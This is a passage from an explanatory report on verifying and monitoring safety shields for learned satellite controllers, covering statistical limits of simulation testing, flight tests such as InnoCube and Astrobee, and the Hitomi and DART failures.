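The service distributes information and leaves the decision to each company. Oktenli wants it to stay that way, with each warning including the age of the data, the model, and the source of the error estimate. He also suggests that companies record who has accepted responsibility for moving, for how long, and when the arrangement ends. He doesn't think every company needs the same probability threshold.

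### What the law requires

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard for other states' interests and to consult those states before activities that could cause harmful interference. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state is liable for damage to another state's satellite only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Neither treaty determines which of two satellites must give way. Fault would be hard to establish if each satellite had correctly followed its own software's rules.

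In the United States, the FCC can attach conditions to a company's licence. SpaceX publishes its manoeuvres because it volunteered to, and the FCC referred to those commitments in its 2021 and 2022 orders. Few other companies have to report theirs, so nobody can compare Starlink's rate with the rest of the industry. SpaceX wants every company to be required to report manoeuvres, which would help it commercially but also help anyone trying to estimate the risk.

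The FCC voted 3–0 on 22 July 2026 to adopt new satellite licensing rules. The rules are meant to speed up licensing, according to the headline of Politico's report on the vote, which is listed in Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026).

The regulator also decides how many satellites may fly, and the FCC has authorised 15,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. At the present rate of 46 manoeuvres per satellite per year, they would make 690,000 manoeuvres a year. The number would probably be higher because, as Sgobba points out, doubling the satellites in an orbital band roughly quadruples the pairs that could collide.

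## Testing the safeguards on the ground and in orbit

Engineers may call a safeguard verified because they proved something about a model of it, ran it many times in simulation, tested it on real hardware, or flew it. Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, and a lot of one kind can't make up for having none of another.

### What "verified" can mean

A proof covers every case in its model, however rare. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes one by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and researchers at Stanford, for a neural network that steers a simulated spacecraft to a docking port in two dimensions. They proved that the spacecraft would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region and would never arrive too fast. So far, the method works only for networks with few inputs and outputs and for fairly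 simple motion. These limits are a good reason to put a safeguard behind a policy, because engineers can often prove something about a filter or a list of flight modes when the network itself is too complicated to analyse.

A safety proof can't show that its model matches the real satellite. Reed and colleagues note that their guarantees hold for the safety model, whose probabilities come from a physics simulator. If the real battery charges more slowly than the simulated one, the satellite may run out of power even though the proof is correct.

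Simulations estimate how often something goes wrong under the conditions engineers simulate. They can include physics too complicated for a proof, but they may miss rare failures, and any mistake in the simulator affects every run.

A hardware test shows whether the software runs fast enough on a real processor and works with real sensors and motors. Abate and colleagues ran such a test for a minute, using a joystick and a floating platform. These tests are usually too short to measure a failure rate.

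A record from orbit includes the effects of radiation, worn parts, operators' mistakes and anything else the engineers overlooked. But it covers only the conditions the satellite has encountered and the software that flew. A company that retrains its policy or recomputes its shield can't assume the old record still applies.

Hobbs and colleagues quote NASA's terms for the formal steps in their 2022 paper on readiness levels. Qualification tests whether a design meets its requirements in the expected environment, and includes some tests at the extremes. Certification is an audit in which an authority decides whether the evidence is good enough for flight. A system is "flight proven" once documented results from a real mission show that the final version worked. Engineers qualify and certify a design once, however many copies they build. This saves a fleet a great deal of work, but any error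 that the tests missed will be in every copy.

### How far simulation counts reach

The survival percentages in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 2025 study are consistent with 600 six-day runs for each combination of policy and shield, since one loss in 600 gives 99.83% survival and two give 99.67%. They are also consistent with a multiple of 600, such as 1,200, so the figure of 600 is an inference.

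Suppose a shield lost no satellites in 600 runs. The highest loss rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which 600 successes in a row would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{600} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.5\%$$

At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 satellites would lose roughly 310 a year if the company replaced each one it lost. The true rate is probably much lower, but the test can't rule out the higher one.

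The computed shields together had three losses in 5,400 runs. If all nine combinations of policy and computed shield are equally safe, pooling their results lowers the upper limit to about 0.14% per run. The same fleet could still lose more than one satellite every six days.

The next table shows what longer tests could establish, assuming that no satellite fails and that the risk stays constant over time.

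| Six-day runs without a loss | Simulated flight | Losses per year the test can't rule out, in a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | about 10 years | about 310 |
| 6,000 | about 96 years | about 31 |
| 60,000 | about 960 years | about 3 |
| 187,000 | about 3,000 years | about 1 |

A real fleet of 1,000 satellites would have to fly for three years without a loss to match the last row. Simulators can run much faster than real time and on many computers at once, so 187,000 runs may be feasible.

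However, more runs reduce only the sampling error. In the 2025 simulation, the policy receives perfect measurements of everything it observes. The battery starts at least 40% full, and the wheels at no more than half their maximum speed. Even a million runs under these conditions wouldn't show how a shield performs with a faulty battery gauge.

Risk scales for single missions can also make a fleet's risk look smaller than it is. On a NASA scale reproduced in Hobbs and colleagues' readiness paper, the lowest category, "not likely", covers every probability up to 20%. In a fleet of 1,000, a 20% risk could mean 200 lost satellites. A single satellite with a 0.5% chance of failing every six days would have a 27% chance of failing within a year, which is a "low likelihood" on the same scale.

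### The STARS programme

AFRL's *STARS*, a short description of the laboratory's three-year Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme, starts with the question "What would it take to put a neural network control system on a spacecraft?" The programme tried to answer it by building the learned controller, the safety filter and the operator's controls together. Its main test case is a hypothetical mission in which one or more satellites fly around another spacecraft and inspect it.

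A neural network trained by reinforcement learning outputs a thrust or rotation command, which the filter checks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter enforces 14 constraints at once, including limits on distance, speed, temperature, battery charge and the angle between a sensor and the Sun. As in Dunlap and colleagues' inspection tests, it makes the smallest correction that meets the limits and has a separate switch for total fuel use.

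The operator is on the loop, which means supervising the satellite and intervening when needed. The team trained several networks before the mission, and the operator chooses which one controls the satellite, for example one that saves fuel or one that works faster. The operator can also change the filter's limits, rank them by priority, or turn some of them off through the interface. If the satellite still behaves unacceptably, the operator can send scripted commands that override the network. The team had also hoped to let operators change the network's goals during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough.

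These controls make the system more practical but harder to verify. Each combination of limits and priorities gives the filter a different problem to solve, and engineers can't test them all. For example, an operator who turns off the minimum distance removes the protection that the collision tests checked.

The team tested the system in a laboratory where drones stand in for satellites. A computer calculates how the satellites would move in orbit, scales the paths down to fit the room, and makes the drones follow them. In the first tests, the network and the filter received simulated data, and the drones only acted out the result. The team then fed the drones' measured positions back to the controller, which stayed on task and within the safety limits despite real flying errors. Operators could also switch networks and change limits while the drones were flying.

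The drone tests are a useful check on whether the safeguards can handle noisy measurements and whether all the software works together. They are weaker evidence about spaceflight because a simulator still supplies the orbital motion and the drones have propellers instead of thrusters. Hobbs and colleagues' summary doesn't give a failure rate for these tests.

The team also timed the software on processors of the kind used on satellites. In the tests, the networks and most versions of the filter always took less than 2 milliseconds, while a controller that updates ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each step. But the longest time measured in a test isn't a guaranteed maximum. The filter finished sooner when the network's commands were already safe, so timing tests need to include plenty of unsafe ones.

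These tests used commercial processors and radiation-tolerant ones, which withstand some radiation but may still make errors. None used radiation-hardened processors, which are the most robust and usually the slowest. A mission that needs one would have to repeat the timing tests.

STARS did not test its system in orbit. The team designed the interface with advice from members of the US Space Force, but the largest gap in the ground testing is that it did not establish whether the interface helps operators understand the satellite or notice when the network is outside the conditions it was trained for. Hobbs and colleagues planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators. Until such a study shows that operators recognise trouble in time and choose the right response, the override remains unproven as a safeguard.

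### Readiness levels for trusted autonomy

NASA has long rated the maturity of technology on a scale from 1 to 9. Hobbs and colleagues argued in 2022 that autonomy needs a second scale, because a company also has to decide how much authority to give the software. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness levels, written by a group from the Space Force, NASA and the US National Reconnaissance Office, use separate scales for readiness and trust.

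| Level | Readiness | Trust: who finds the system acceptable and understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an idea, with some risks considered | the designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | a first simulation with simplified physics | the designer |
| 3 | early prototype software | a tester |
| 4 | a prototype tested in a small number of simulated scenarios | a tester, in varied conditions that include likely errors |
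| 5 | real-time tests with realistic inputs, for example on drones | an operator, in simulation |
| 6 | flight-standard software that meets its qualification criteria on suitable hardware | an operator, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | a demonstration in space or something close to it | an operator, in real operations |
| 8 | all formal tests passed on the final system | an operator, in varied conditions that include known errors |
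| 9 | successful missions in several programmes | the whole community of operators |

A gap between the two scores is a warning that operators trust the software too much or too little.

By these definitions, the drone and processor tests would put STARS at about level 5 for readiness. Its trust level is probably lower, because the study with operators had not yet taken place. These are rough estimates, and the STARS team says it needs more research to place the system on the scale.

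The levels are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of safety. Level 8 requires a system to pass "all necessary formal tests" but doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so a safeguard could reach it after 600 simulations or 600,000. The published definitions also seem to contain an editing mistake. The level 7 entry on software repeats the level 3 entry word for word and requires only early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

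The same paper suggests ways to test manoeuvres in orbit without risking a collision. In one, a real satellite practises docking with a second satellite simulated on a computer on the ground. In another, two real satellites fly 50 kilometres apart while their software behaves as if the distance were one kilometre. If the safeguard fails, engineers see a collision in the data, but no satellite is damaged. These tests would suit a safety filter because engineers could deliberately pair it with a dangerous controller.

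### Planners that flew before learned policies

Software made decisions aboard spacecraft long before anyone flew a learned policy. According to Hobbs and colleagues' account of STARS, a program called the Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space One, launched in 1998, without human supervision for a total of 24 hours. The program planned the spacecraft's activities, while conventional control software carried out the turns.

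In the 2000s, NASA's Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment did similar work on the satellite Earth Observing-1. Its software looked for events such as volcanic eruptions in new images and planned follow-up observations on board. The planner used a model of the satellite's limits, a separate program checked commands as it carried them out, and the satellite's ordinary fault protection stayed active underneath. If one layer made a mistake, another could stop it before it reached the hardware.

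Mars rovers have gained autonomy in stages. Before engineers let a program called AEGIS choose and observe its own targets, they had it plan more and more of the activity without carrying it out. The rover Curiosity also has a simple safeguard for driving: software checks quantities such as the rover's tilt eight times a second and stops the drive if one is outside its limits. Stopping is a good fallback because a rover can stand still while it waits for instructions.

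Few flights have tested a group of spacecraft. Wang writes that practical demonstrations of onboard AI have so far involved single spacecraft, for example to screen out cloudy images. He rates the difficulty of deploying and verifying autonomous fleets as very high, compared with moderate for AI on one satellite. NASA's Starling swarm is an exception, and Zilberstein and colleagues write that it was partly meant to build flight experience for immature software. But Whitney and Melville point out that the Stanford experiment in which Starling's satellites navigated by observing each other used conventional estimation methods and no machine learning.

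### Learned controllers in orbit

On 27 May 2025, a learned policy flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 centimetres wide, inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The policy directly controlled the force and torque that the robot produces with fans. In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock again.

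The first docking attempt failed, possibly because the robot's position estimate was wrong. When the software detected that the position error was above a set threshold, it automatically returned control to the robot's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked during a loss of signal, when the operator presumably couldn't have stopped it.

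This is the simplest form of switching safeguard, and it worked when the team needed it. It reacts only after an error, unlike the switching filters that Dunlap and colleagues tested. The policy was less accurate than the standard controller. Chapin and colleagues say that verifiable safety guarantees for learned control need more research.

The University of Würzburg tested a learned controller on a free-flying satellite five months later. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite orbiting at about 520 kilometres. The network commands the torque of three reaction wheels once a second. In its first test, on 30 October 2025, it turned the satellite to the requested orientation in 114 seconds and then kept the error on each axis below one degree.

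Djebko and colleagues call the InnoCube test the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Astrobee's policy had already controlled a robot's orientation in orbit, so the claim holds only if robots inside a space station are excluded. InnoCube is the closer comparison for a satellite fleet.

A set of fixed rules, which the team calls a safety cage, limited what the network could do:

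- The software capped the commanded torque and the speed of each wheel. In the first test, two wheels could turn at up to 1,000 revolutions per minute and the third at up to 500, although the hardware can reach 16,400.
- A separate monitor compared the satellite's measurements with the limits. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the monitor switched the controller off.
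- Later tests without live supervision could last at most 15 minutes.

After a shutdown, InnoCube sends no commands to its wheels or magnets, and later turns the wheels off. It can drift safely because it has solar panels on all four long sides and generates more power than it uses, even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side might run out of power, so another company would need to check its own satellite before copying the fallback.

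Operators ran the first tests live during ground contacts of up to 12 minutes. They could change the limits by radio, and they had to reset the satellite after any shutdown. During the later tests, the satellite followed a stored list of commands, and the monitor had to work without operators between contacts.

The flight also shows how much a simulator can leave out, since the simulation included none of the following wheel problems. After the operators switched the wheels on, each one did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond, or its measured speed jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In a series of repeated turns on 17 December, the satellite took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle, compared with the 34 to 38 seconds or so implied by the researchers' simulation of the same turns.

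The controller still worked, partly because the team had varied the satellite's properties and disturbances during training. But a shield computed with the simulator would have used the wrong timing. The team measured the pointing error with the same gyroscopes that guided the controller, so the satellite could also have drifted slightly without the data showing it.

### Recommendations and schedules

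Whitney and Melville tested a policy that makes the kind of choice a shield is meant to check. The policy ran in an isolated part of the onboard computer on a small satellite called LIME. It used information based on the satellite's measurements to choose between charging, slowing the reaction wheels and drifting with no task, but it could not carry out its choices.

Running a policy on real data without carrying out its recommendations is a cheap and nearly harmless way to find out whether it makes sensible choices. The test can't show what would happen if the satellite followed those recommendations. If the policy recommends drifting when the satellite should charge, the actual commands may charge the battery anyway, so the consequences of the mistake never appear.

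Whitney and Melville's plan gives the policy more authority in stages. They first train it in simulation and examine its choices in simple cases, such as a nearly empty battery with the panels facing away from the Sun. They then test it on a ground copy of the satellite and on the satellite itself. After that, a person would approve each recommendation, and in the final stage people would approve only the types of action in advance. They demonstrated the stages up to the test on the satellite and left the last two, which give the policy real authority, for later.

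NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, launched in September 2025, has used a learned scheduler by default since the mission began, according to *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (2026). The software arranges observations over a long period within limits on power, temperature, pointing and data. This use is more demanding than a seven-minute test because the mission depends on it. But the software seems to prepare schedules in advance, so other programs or people can probably check a schedule before the spacecraft follows it.

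| Mission | What the learned software controlled | What limited it | What people could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee, May 2025 | force and torque | an error threshold and a switch to the standard controller | start another attempt after a failure |
| InnoCube, from October 2025 | torque of three reaction wheels | caps on torque and wheel speed, automatic shutdown, 15-minute tests | change the limits and reset the satellite |
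| LIME, 2025 | nothing, because it only made recommendations | isolation from the command system | keep full control |
| Carruthers, launched September 2025 | the observation schedule | the mission's scheduling limits | probably review schedules in advance |

The accounts of these four missions don't describe a learned policy that flew behind a shield computed from a safety model. InnoCube used fixed rules, Astrobee used a threshold and a backup controller, and LIME had no command authority. The Carruthers case is less clear because its paper cites research on masking invalid actions, and a scheduler could use a mask to exclude observations that break a limit. Such a mask would resemble a shield, but it wouldn't necessarily include the estimated risks that Reed and colleagues calculate. Another mission may have flown a computed shield, but the survival figures for shielded imaging satellites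 all come from simulation.

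## How a verified safeguard can still fail

Engineers verify a safeguard for a particular model of the satellite, assuming that its measurements are right and its fallback works. These conditions can stop holding after launch even if no one changes the safeguard. In the two best-documented cases, Japan's Hitomi observatory and NASA's DART spacecraft, the protective software worked as programmed, but the missions still failed.

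### A battery that ages

Suppose a shield requires the battery to be at least half full before each eclipse. A new battery holds 200 watt-hours and the satellite draws 100 watts, so a 35-minute eclipse uses about 58 watt-hours. If the battery starts half full, at 100 watt-hours, it ends with about 42, or 21% of capacity, just above the 20% minimum.

Some years later, the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity. Half full, it now holds 80 watt-hours, and the same eclipse leaves 22, or 14%. The satellite breaks the limit every time, even though the shield applies its rule correctly.

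If $E$ is the energy used in the eclipse and $C$ the battery's capacity, the satellite has to start with a charge of at least

$$s_{min} = 0.20 + \frac{E}{C}$$

This is 49% for the new battery and 56% for the old one. The 50% rule stops being safe once the battery has lost only 3% of its capacity.

A computed list has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Once a battery has lost a fifth of its capacity, every mode that uses power lowers the percentage charge 25% faster than when the battery was new. The safety model's probabilities are then wrong for all those modes, and nothing in the list shows the error.

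The battery gauge can make things worse by overstating the remaining charge. Some gauges count the energy drawn since the last full charge and subtract it from the capacity in their settings. If that setting is still 200 watt-hours, the gauge reads 50% after the satellite has drawn 100, even though the old battery has only 60 left. The eclipse would leave less than 2 watt-hours.

The simplest remedy is to compute the list for a battery at the end of its life. The satellite then charges more than it needs to in its early years and takes fewer pictures. A company can avoid much of this by measuring the battery as it ages. Engineers can compare the predicted charge with the actual charge at every eclipse and recompute the list when the gap between them grows.

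Software on board could also widen its own margins. In a method called adaptive conformal inference, the software predicts a range for the result, and then adjusts the width of the range after seeing what happened:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the miss rate that engineers accept, $e_t$ is 1 if the last result fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller $\alpha_t$ gives a wider range. With $\alpha$ at 1%, one miss widens the range as much as 99 hits narrow it. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies this kind of method to safety filters.

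Adjusting a safeguard after its predictions miss suits a battery that fades over thousands of eclipses. It would do little about a cell that fails overnight, because the first miss might disable the satellite. A fixed allowance, like the one Abate and colleagues made for disturbance torques, works from the start, but engineers have to guess its size before launch.

### Hitomi

The Japanese space agency JAXA launched Hitomi, an X-ray observatory, on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) attributes the loss to a falsely detected rotation and a recovery mode that made the satellite spin faster.

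Hitomi worked out its orientation from two kinds of sensor. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning many times a second, but with a small constant error that added up over time. A star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, measured the orientation directly, but less often. The software could compare the two to estimate the gyroscopes' error and subtract it.

Early on 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a new target. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view for about 40 minutes, starting as the turn was ending. When the view cleared, the software restarted its estimate of the gyroscope error. The designers had chosen settings that let this estimate jump at first, because it then settled sooner and left more time for observation. They relied on the star tracker to correct the jump. But the star tracker lost its lock within minutes, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.

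At that rate, the calculated orientation was off by more than one degree within three minutes. The software ignored star tracker readings that differed from its own calculation by more than one degree, since such readings are usually noise. So when the star tracker found the stars again, the software rejected its correct readings and kept using the wrong orientation.

The reaction wheels then acted to counter a rotation that wasn't happening, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees an hour. Hitomi's electromagnets couldn't unload the wheels properly because they were controlled using the same false orientation. After about six hours the wheels reached their momentum limit, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters.

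The satellite's thruster settings were wrong, and had been on board for nearly four weeks. A support company had recalculated them in February because extending a long boom would change the satellite's balance. One program produced a table with some negative numbers, which an operator had to type into a second program as positive ones. The operator, who was doing this for the first time and had no manual, kept the minus signs. Nobody ran the result through the simulator. According to JAXA's reconstruction, the thrusters accelerated the spin until the solar panels broke off at their bases, which would take a spin rate of about 150 degrees a second.

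Hitomi carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the false rotation hours earlier. The satellite's designers left it out of the decision to enter safe mode because it measured accurately only up to 20 degrees from the Sun's expected direction, while normal observations allowed 30, and they wanted to avoid needless safe modes. They also decided against a rule that would have reacted once the Sun was more than 41 degrees off. At 22 degrees an hour, the satellite would have passed that limit after about two hours, roughly four hours before it resorted to thrusters.

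An earlier trigger would also have helped because Hitomi had a gentler safe mode that used only the reaction wheels. JAXA's analysis suggests that this mode would have solved the problem by switching to a backup computer and resetting the false estimate. But when the trigger was too much momentum in the wheels, the satellite was designed to switch from this mode to the thrusters almost at once.

Hitomi's operators also missed a chance to intervene. After the fault, the satellite passed over stations in Spain and Australia three times, the first nearly five hours before it broke up. Its telemetry showed the wrong orientation and low power, but the team used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance.

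### DART

NASA's DART, a 2005 mission unrelated to the later asteroid-impact mission of the same name, was supposed to approach an old satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground. It could not receive commands, which its designers considered appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. Eleven hours into the mission, it hit MUBLCOM. Both spacecraft stayed in orbit, and MUBLCOM resumed operating.

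NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a GPS receiver that measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 metres a second. The navigation software compared its estimates with its measurements and restarted the calculation whenever they differed too much. Each restart took in the faulty velocity, so the estimate drifted again, and the software restarted the calculation about every three minutes for the whole mission. The spacecraft kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that existed only in the calculation. Ground staff could see the high fuel use but couldn't do anything about it.

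The team knew about the velocity error but had never installed the fix. Most of them thought the software didn't use that measurement. The simulator assumed a perfect receiver, so the tests showed no problem. Late in development, engineers had also changed the gain, which sets how much weight the software gives the measurements. NASA found that the restarts would have stopped with the original gain. With the launch date close, the team skipped the tests that would have shown this.

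DART was supposed to start measuring its distance from MUBLCOM with a dedicated sensor after passing through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind the target. It missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the sensor never started measuring distance. From then on, DART could steer accurately towards MUBLCOM but had no accurate measurement of how far away it was.

DART's collision-avoidance software started 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance software. At the moment of collision, the spacecraft was closing at 1.5 metres a second, while the data showed it 130 metres away and retreating.

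### Which checks would have caught the errors

| Error | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Hitomi's software rejected the star tracker for hours | an alarm or a switch to safe mode after a few minutes of rejected readings |
| Hitomi turned away from the Sun | a comparison with the sun sensor or the power from the panels |
| Hitomi's thruster settings had the wrong sign | a program that refuses negative values, or one run in the simulator |
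| DART's receiver measured velocity wrongly | a simulation that includes the receiver's known error |
| DART's changed gain kept the restarts going | a repeat of the tests on flight hardware after the change |
| DART missed the sphere | simulated approaches with realistic navigation errors |
| DART's collision avoidance used faulty data | a distance sensor separate from the navigation system |

A mathematical proof of the safeguard's logic would have caught few of these errors, because most of them entered through its data and settings.

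A safeguard needs an independent sensor as well as separate software. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends separating the choice of a plan from the decision about which commands may run, so that an error in the planner and its model doesn't also disable the check. DART's software had that separation, but it didn't help because both parts read the same faulty data. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind use sensors completely independent of the main navigation to detect collisions.

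When two sensors disagree, the software must choose which one to follow, and Hitomi's chose the wrong one. A third measurement, even a crude one, can settle the disagreement. For example, a solar panel turned 60 degrees away from the Sun produces only about half its power, so a drop of that size in full sunlight means either that the panels are damaged or that the satellite is pointing the wrong way. JAXA now recommends using the sun sensor or the generated power as this third check whenever a satellite can't use its star tracker.

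The charge, wheel speed and turning rate that a shield looks up should not all come from the software that runs the policy. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can keep a system out of any state marked as a collision, but it can't ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle.

### When the safeguard intervenes too much

Hitomi's designers ignored the sun sensor to avoid needless interventions, which reduce observing time and sometimes take control away from the software best able to handle a fault.

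*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, June 2026) studies a learned controller that adapts to broken thrusters or wheels. The controller infers the fault from the satellite's motion and changes its commands to compensate. While it adapts, the satellite may move in ways that look dangerous. A latching shield goes into safe mode at the first sign of trouble and stays there, so the controller never finishes adapting. Shojaei found that such a shield can suppress even a capable controller.

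His remedy is to give the controller a deadline. In the usual form of the method he names, split conformal prediction, engineers simulate $n$ recoveries, sort them by how long they took, and choose the deadline

$$D = T_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $T_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th shortest time and $\alpha$ is the accepted share of successful recoveries that the shield would cut off. With 99 simulated recoveries and $\alpha$ at 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. The shield lets the controller adapt until then and takes over if the satellite hasn't recovered. Shojaei reports that this kept the controller 94.5% autonomous while the shield still caught failed recoveries.

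The 94.5% was measured in Basilisk, the physics simulator that Reed and colleagues also used, not in flight. The controller recovered in 97.8% of cases when an actuator pushed the opposite way to its command, much as Hitomi's thrusters did, and in 94.4% when an actuator pushed too hard or too weakly. An ordinary controller that made no allowance for faults never recovered. But the severity of these faults was within the range used in training. Beyond that range, even a retrained version recovered only 57% to 67% of the time, and quadrupling the training data from the original range made its performance worse.

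The deadline is limited in the same way, because conformal prediction assumes that new recoveries resemble the ones engineers measured. A fault outside the training range could take longer to correct than the deadline allows. The controller might also never recover from it, and the satellite would have lost that time by waiting. The deadline must also leave enough time for the fallback. If a tumbling satellite has 40 minutes of battery left and safe mode needs 15 to find the Sun, the controller can have at most 25.

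A time limit would also have suited Hitomi. JAXA concluded that software should be allowed to reject a star tracker only briefly.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) takes a related approach for robots. The controller may do anything as long as a certified switch to a recovery mode remains possible, so engineers need an accurate model of only the recovery mode. This suits learned controllers, which are hard to model. But it also makes safety depend on a mode that the satellite rarely uses, where an error can go unnoticed, as Hitomi's wrong thruster settings did for a month.

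Even a good safeguard will produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose a policy makes one dangerous choice in 10,000, and the safeguard catches all of those but also rejects 1% of harmless choices. At 480 choices a day, it prevents about one dangerous choice every three weeks and intervenes needlessly about 100 times in the same period. This is acceptable if each intervention means three minutes of charging, but if each meant a day in safe mode, the satellite would spend most of its time there. Papers on safeguards should therefore report false alarms alongside prevented failures, as *Towards Safe World Models* recommends.

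### Actions and dangers missing from the list

A shield can also leave the policy with no allowed action. The spacecraft test in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* required actions guaranteed to keep the satellite safe for two steps. The algorithm could give this guarantee in 59.6% of the model's states, while in 20.4% no action qualified. When the guarantee had to cover all future times, the algorithm found no safe action in any state.

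*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes lowering the requirement as the practical answer. That's often sensible, but it changes what "verified" means, so somebody should make that decision openly.

Safety rules that are each reasonable can contradict each other and leave the satellite with no permitted action. Suppose one rule forbids turning the panels away from the Sun when the charge is below 30%, and another requires the satellite to turn its thruster into position after a collision warning. If a warning arrives when the battery is at 25% and positioning the thruster would turn the panels away from the Sun, every action breaks a rule. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes using existing verification programs to check that a small satellite's safety rules are consistent. Such a check can find the conflict before launch, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority.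 In this example it should probably be the collision rule, since the satellite can recharge afterwards.

In an unforeseen emergency, the action that would save the satellite may not be among the verified ones. If a short circuit in the camera drains the battery, the satellite needs to disconnect the camera. A shield limited to charging, momentum dumping and two kinds of imaging will repeatedly select charging while the camera uses up the power. DART was an extreme case because its operators had no action available.

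Planning for failures in advance helps with those that engineers can identify. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for where a robot could still go after losing one or more actuators. No plan survives every combination of failures, so the planner picks the plan with the best overall chance of success and reports the remaining risk. Reporting that risk is more transparent than listing only the failures a plan can handle. However, the reported risk covers only the failures in the model, and the method doesn't yet include orbital motion.

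Operators need a way to command actions outside the list of verified-safe actions. They could also send a wrong command this way, so it makes sense to restrict it to one satellite at a time and have the permission expire after a few hours.

Conversely, the list can permit a dangerous action because nobody wrote down the danger. Reed and colleagues' safety model tracks charge, wheel speed and turning rate. If an imaging mode kept all three within their limits but pointed the camera at the Sun, the shield would allow it. A learned policy may be more likely than a person to find such a gap, since training rewards whatever produces more pictures and the policy has no general knowledge of what could damage a camera.

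To find dangers that no one has written down, engineers work in two directions. A fault tree starts from a loss, such as an empty battery, and works back to everything that could cause it. A failure modes analysis starts from each part and works forward to what happens if it breaks. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends both. DART had undergone a failure modes analysis, but the engineers had considered only the complete failure of navigation parts, not a receiver that kept working but gave slightly wrong readings.

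### One mistake on every satellite

A company can survive losing one satellite to an aged battery. But satellites launched together age at a similar rate, and if they all carry the same 50% rule, they will all start breaking the limit at about the same time.

Average losses can hide the risk of a shared error. If each of 1,000 satellites has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a fatal fault, the company loses one satellite a year on average and will almost never lose more than five in a year. If there is instead a 0.1% chance per year that a shared error disables every satellite, the average loss is still one a year, but the company would lose all 1,000 at once.

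*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about several systems failing together is a software fault shared by every copy. The established defence is to use different designs instead of identical copies.

A satellite could carry both a computed list of safe actions and a short set of hand-written rules, and start an action only if both permit it. The rules might catch a mistake in the simulations, but not an error that the list and the rules share, such as a wrong battery capacity in the specification. Two checks also reject more harmless actions than one. Giving half the fleet a different safeguard would limit the damage from one error, but it would double the testing and give operators two sets of procedures.

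Updating a few satellites first is cheaper, and OneWeb already introduces changes this way. This works best for errors that show up quickly. If a new list disables 1% of satellites per week, a four-week trial on ten satellites has only about a 33% chance of revealing the problem. With 50 satellites, the chance is about 87%.

The trial group should include satellites with the oldest batteries and satellites in the orbits with the longest eclipses. Operators should also command some of them into their fallback modes. A month of normal operation would not have exposed the error in Hitomi's thruster settings, because nothing used them until the emergency. Testing a thruster mode in orbit carries some risk, so it should follow simulator tests and take place during a long ground contact, with operators ready to stop it.

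### Interventions as a warning

The number of interventions is one of the few early signs that a model has gone stale. If a shield normally corrects about 19 of a satellite's 480 daily choices (4%), 40 corrections in a day are too many to attribute to chance. A rise on one satellite suggests a fault on that satellite, while a rise across the fleet suggests a shared cause, such as a bad update or a change in the upper atmosphere. If the rise is fleet-wide, the company should consider halting updates until it identifies the cause.

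The Hitomi and DART investigations both found warnings that preceded the failure. Hitomi's star trackers had behaved abnormally 19 times before the final day. The operators worked around one type of event and continued test observations before resolving the rest, and JAXA's safety staff at the institute received no substantive report. DART's navigation software restarted roughly 200 times before the collision. A rule that treated the tenth restart as a fault could have made the spacecraft back away early in the mission, while it was still far from its target.

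A low count of shield interventions is weaker evidence. With the ageing battery, the shield intervenes no more often than before, because the rule itself is wrong. On Hitomi, the protection did not trigger for six hours while the satellite turned away from the Sun. Staff therefore also need to compare the safety model's predictions with what happened, such as the battery charge at the end of each eclipse.

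### Who may change the list

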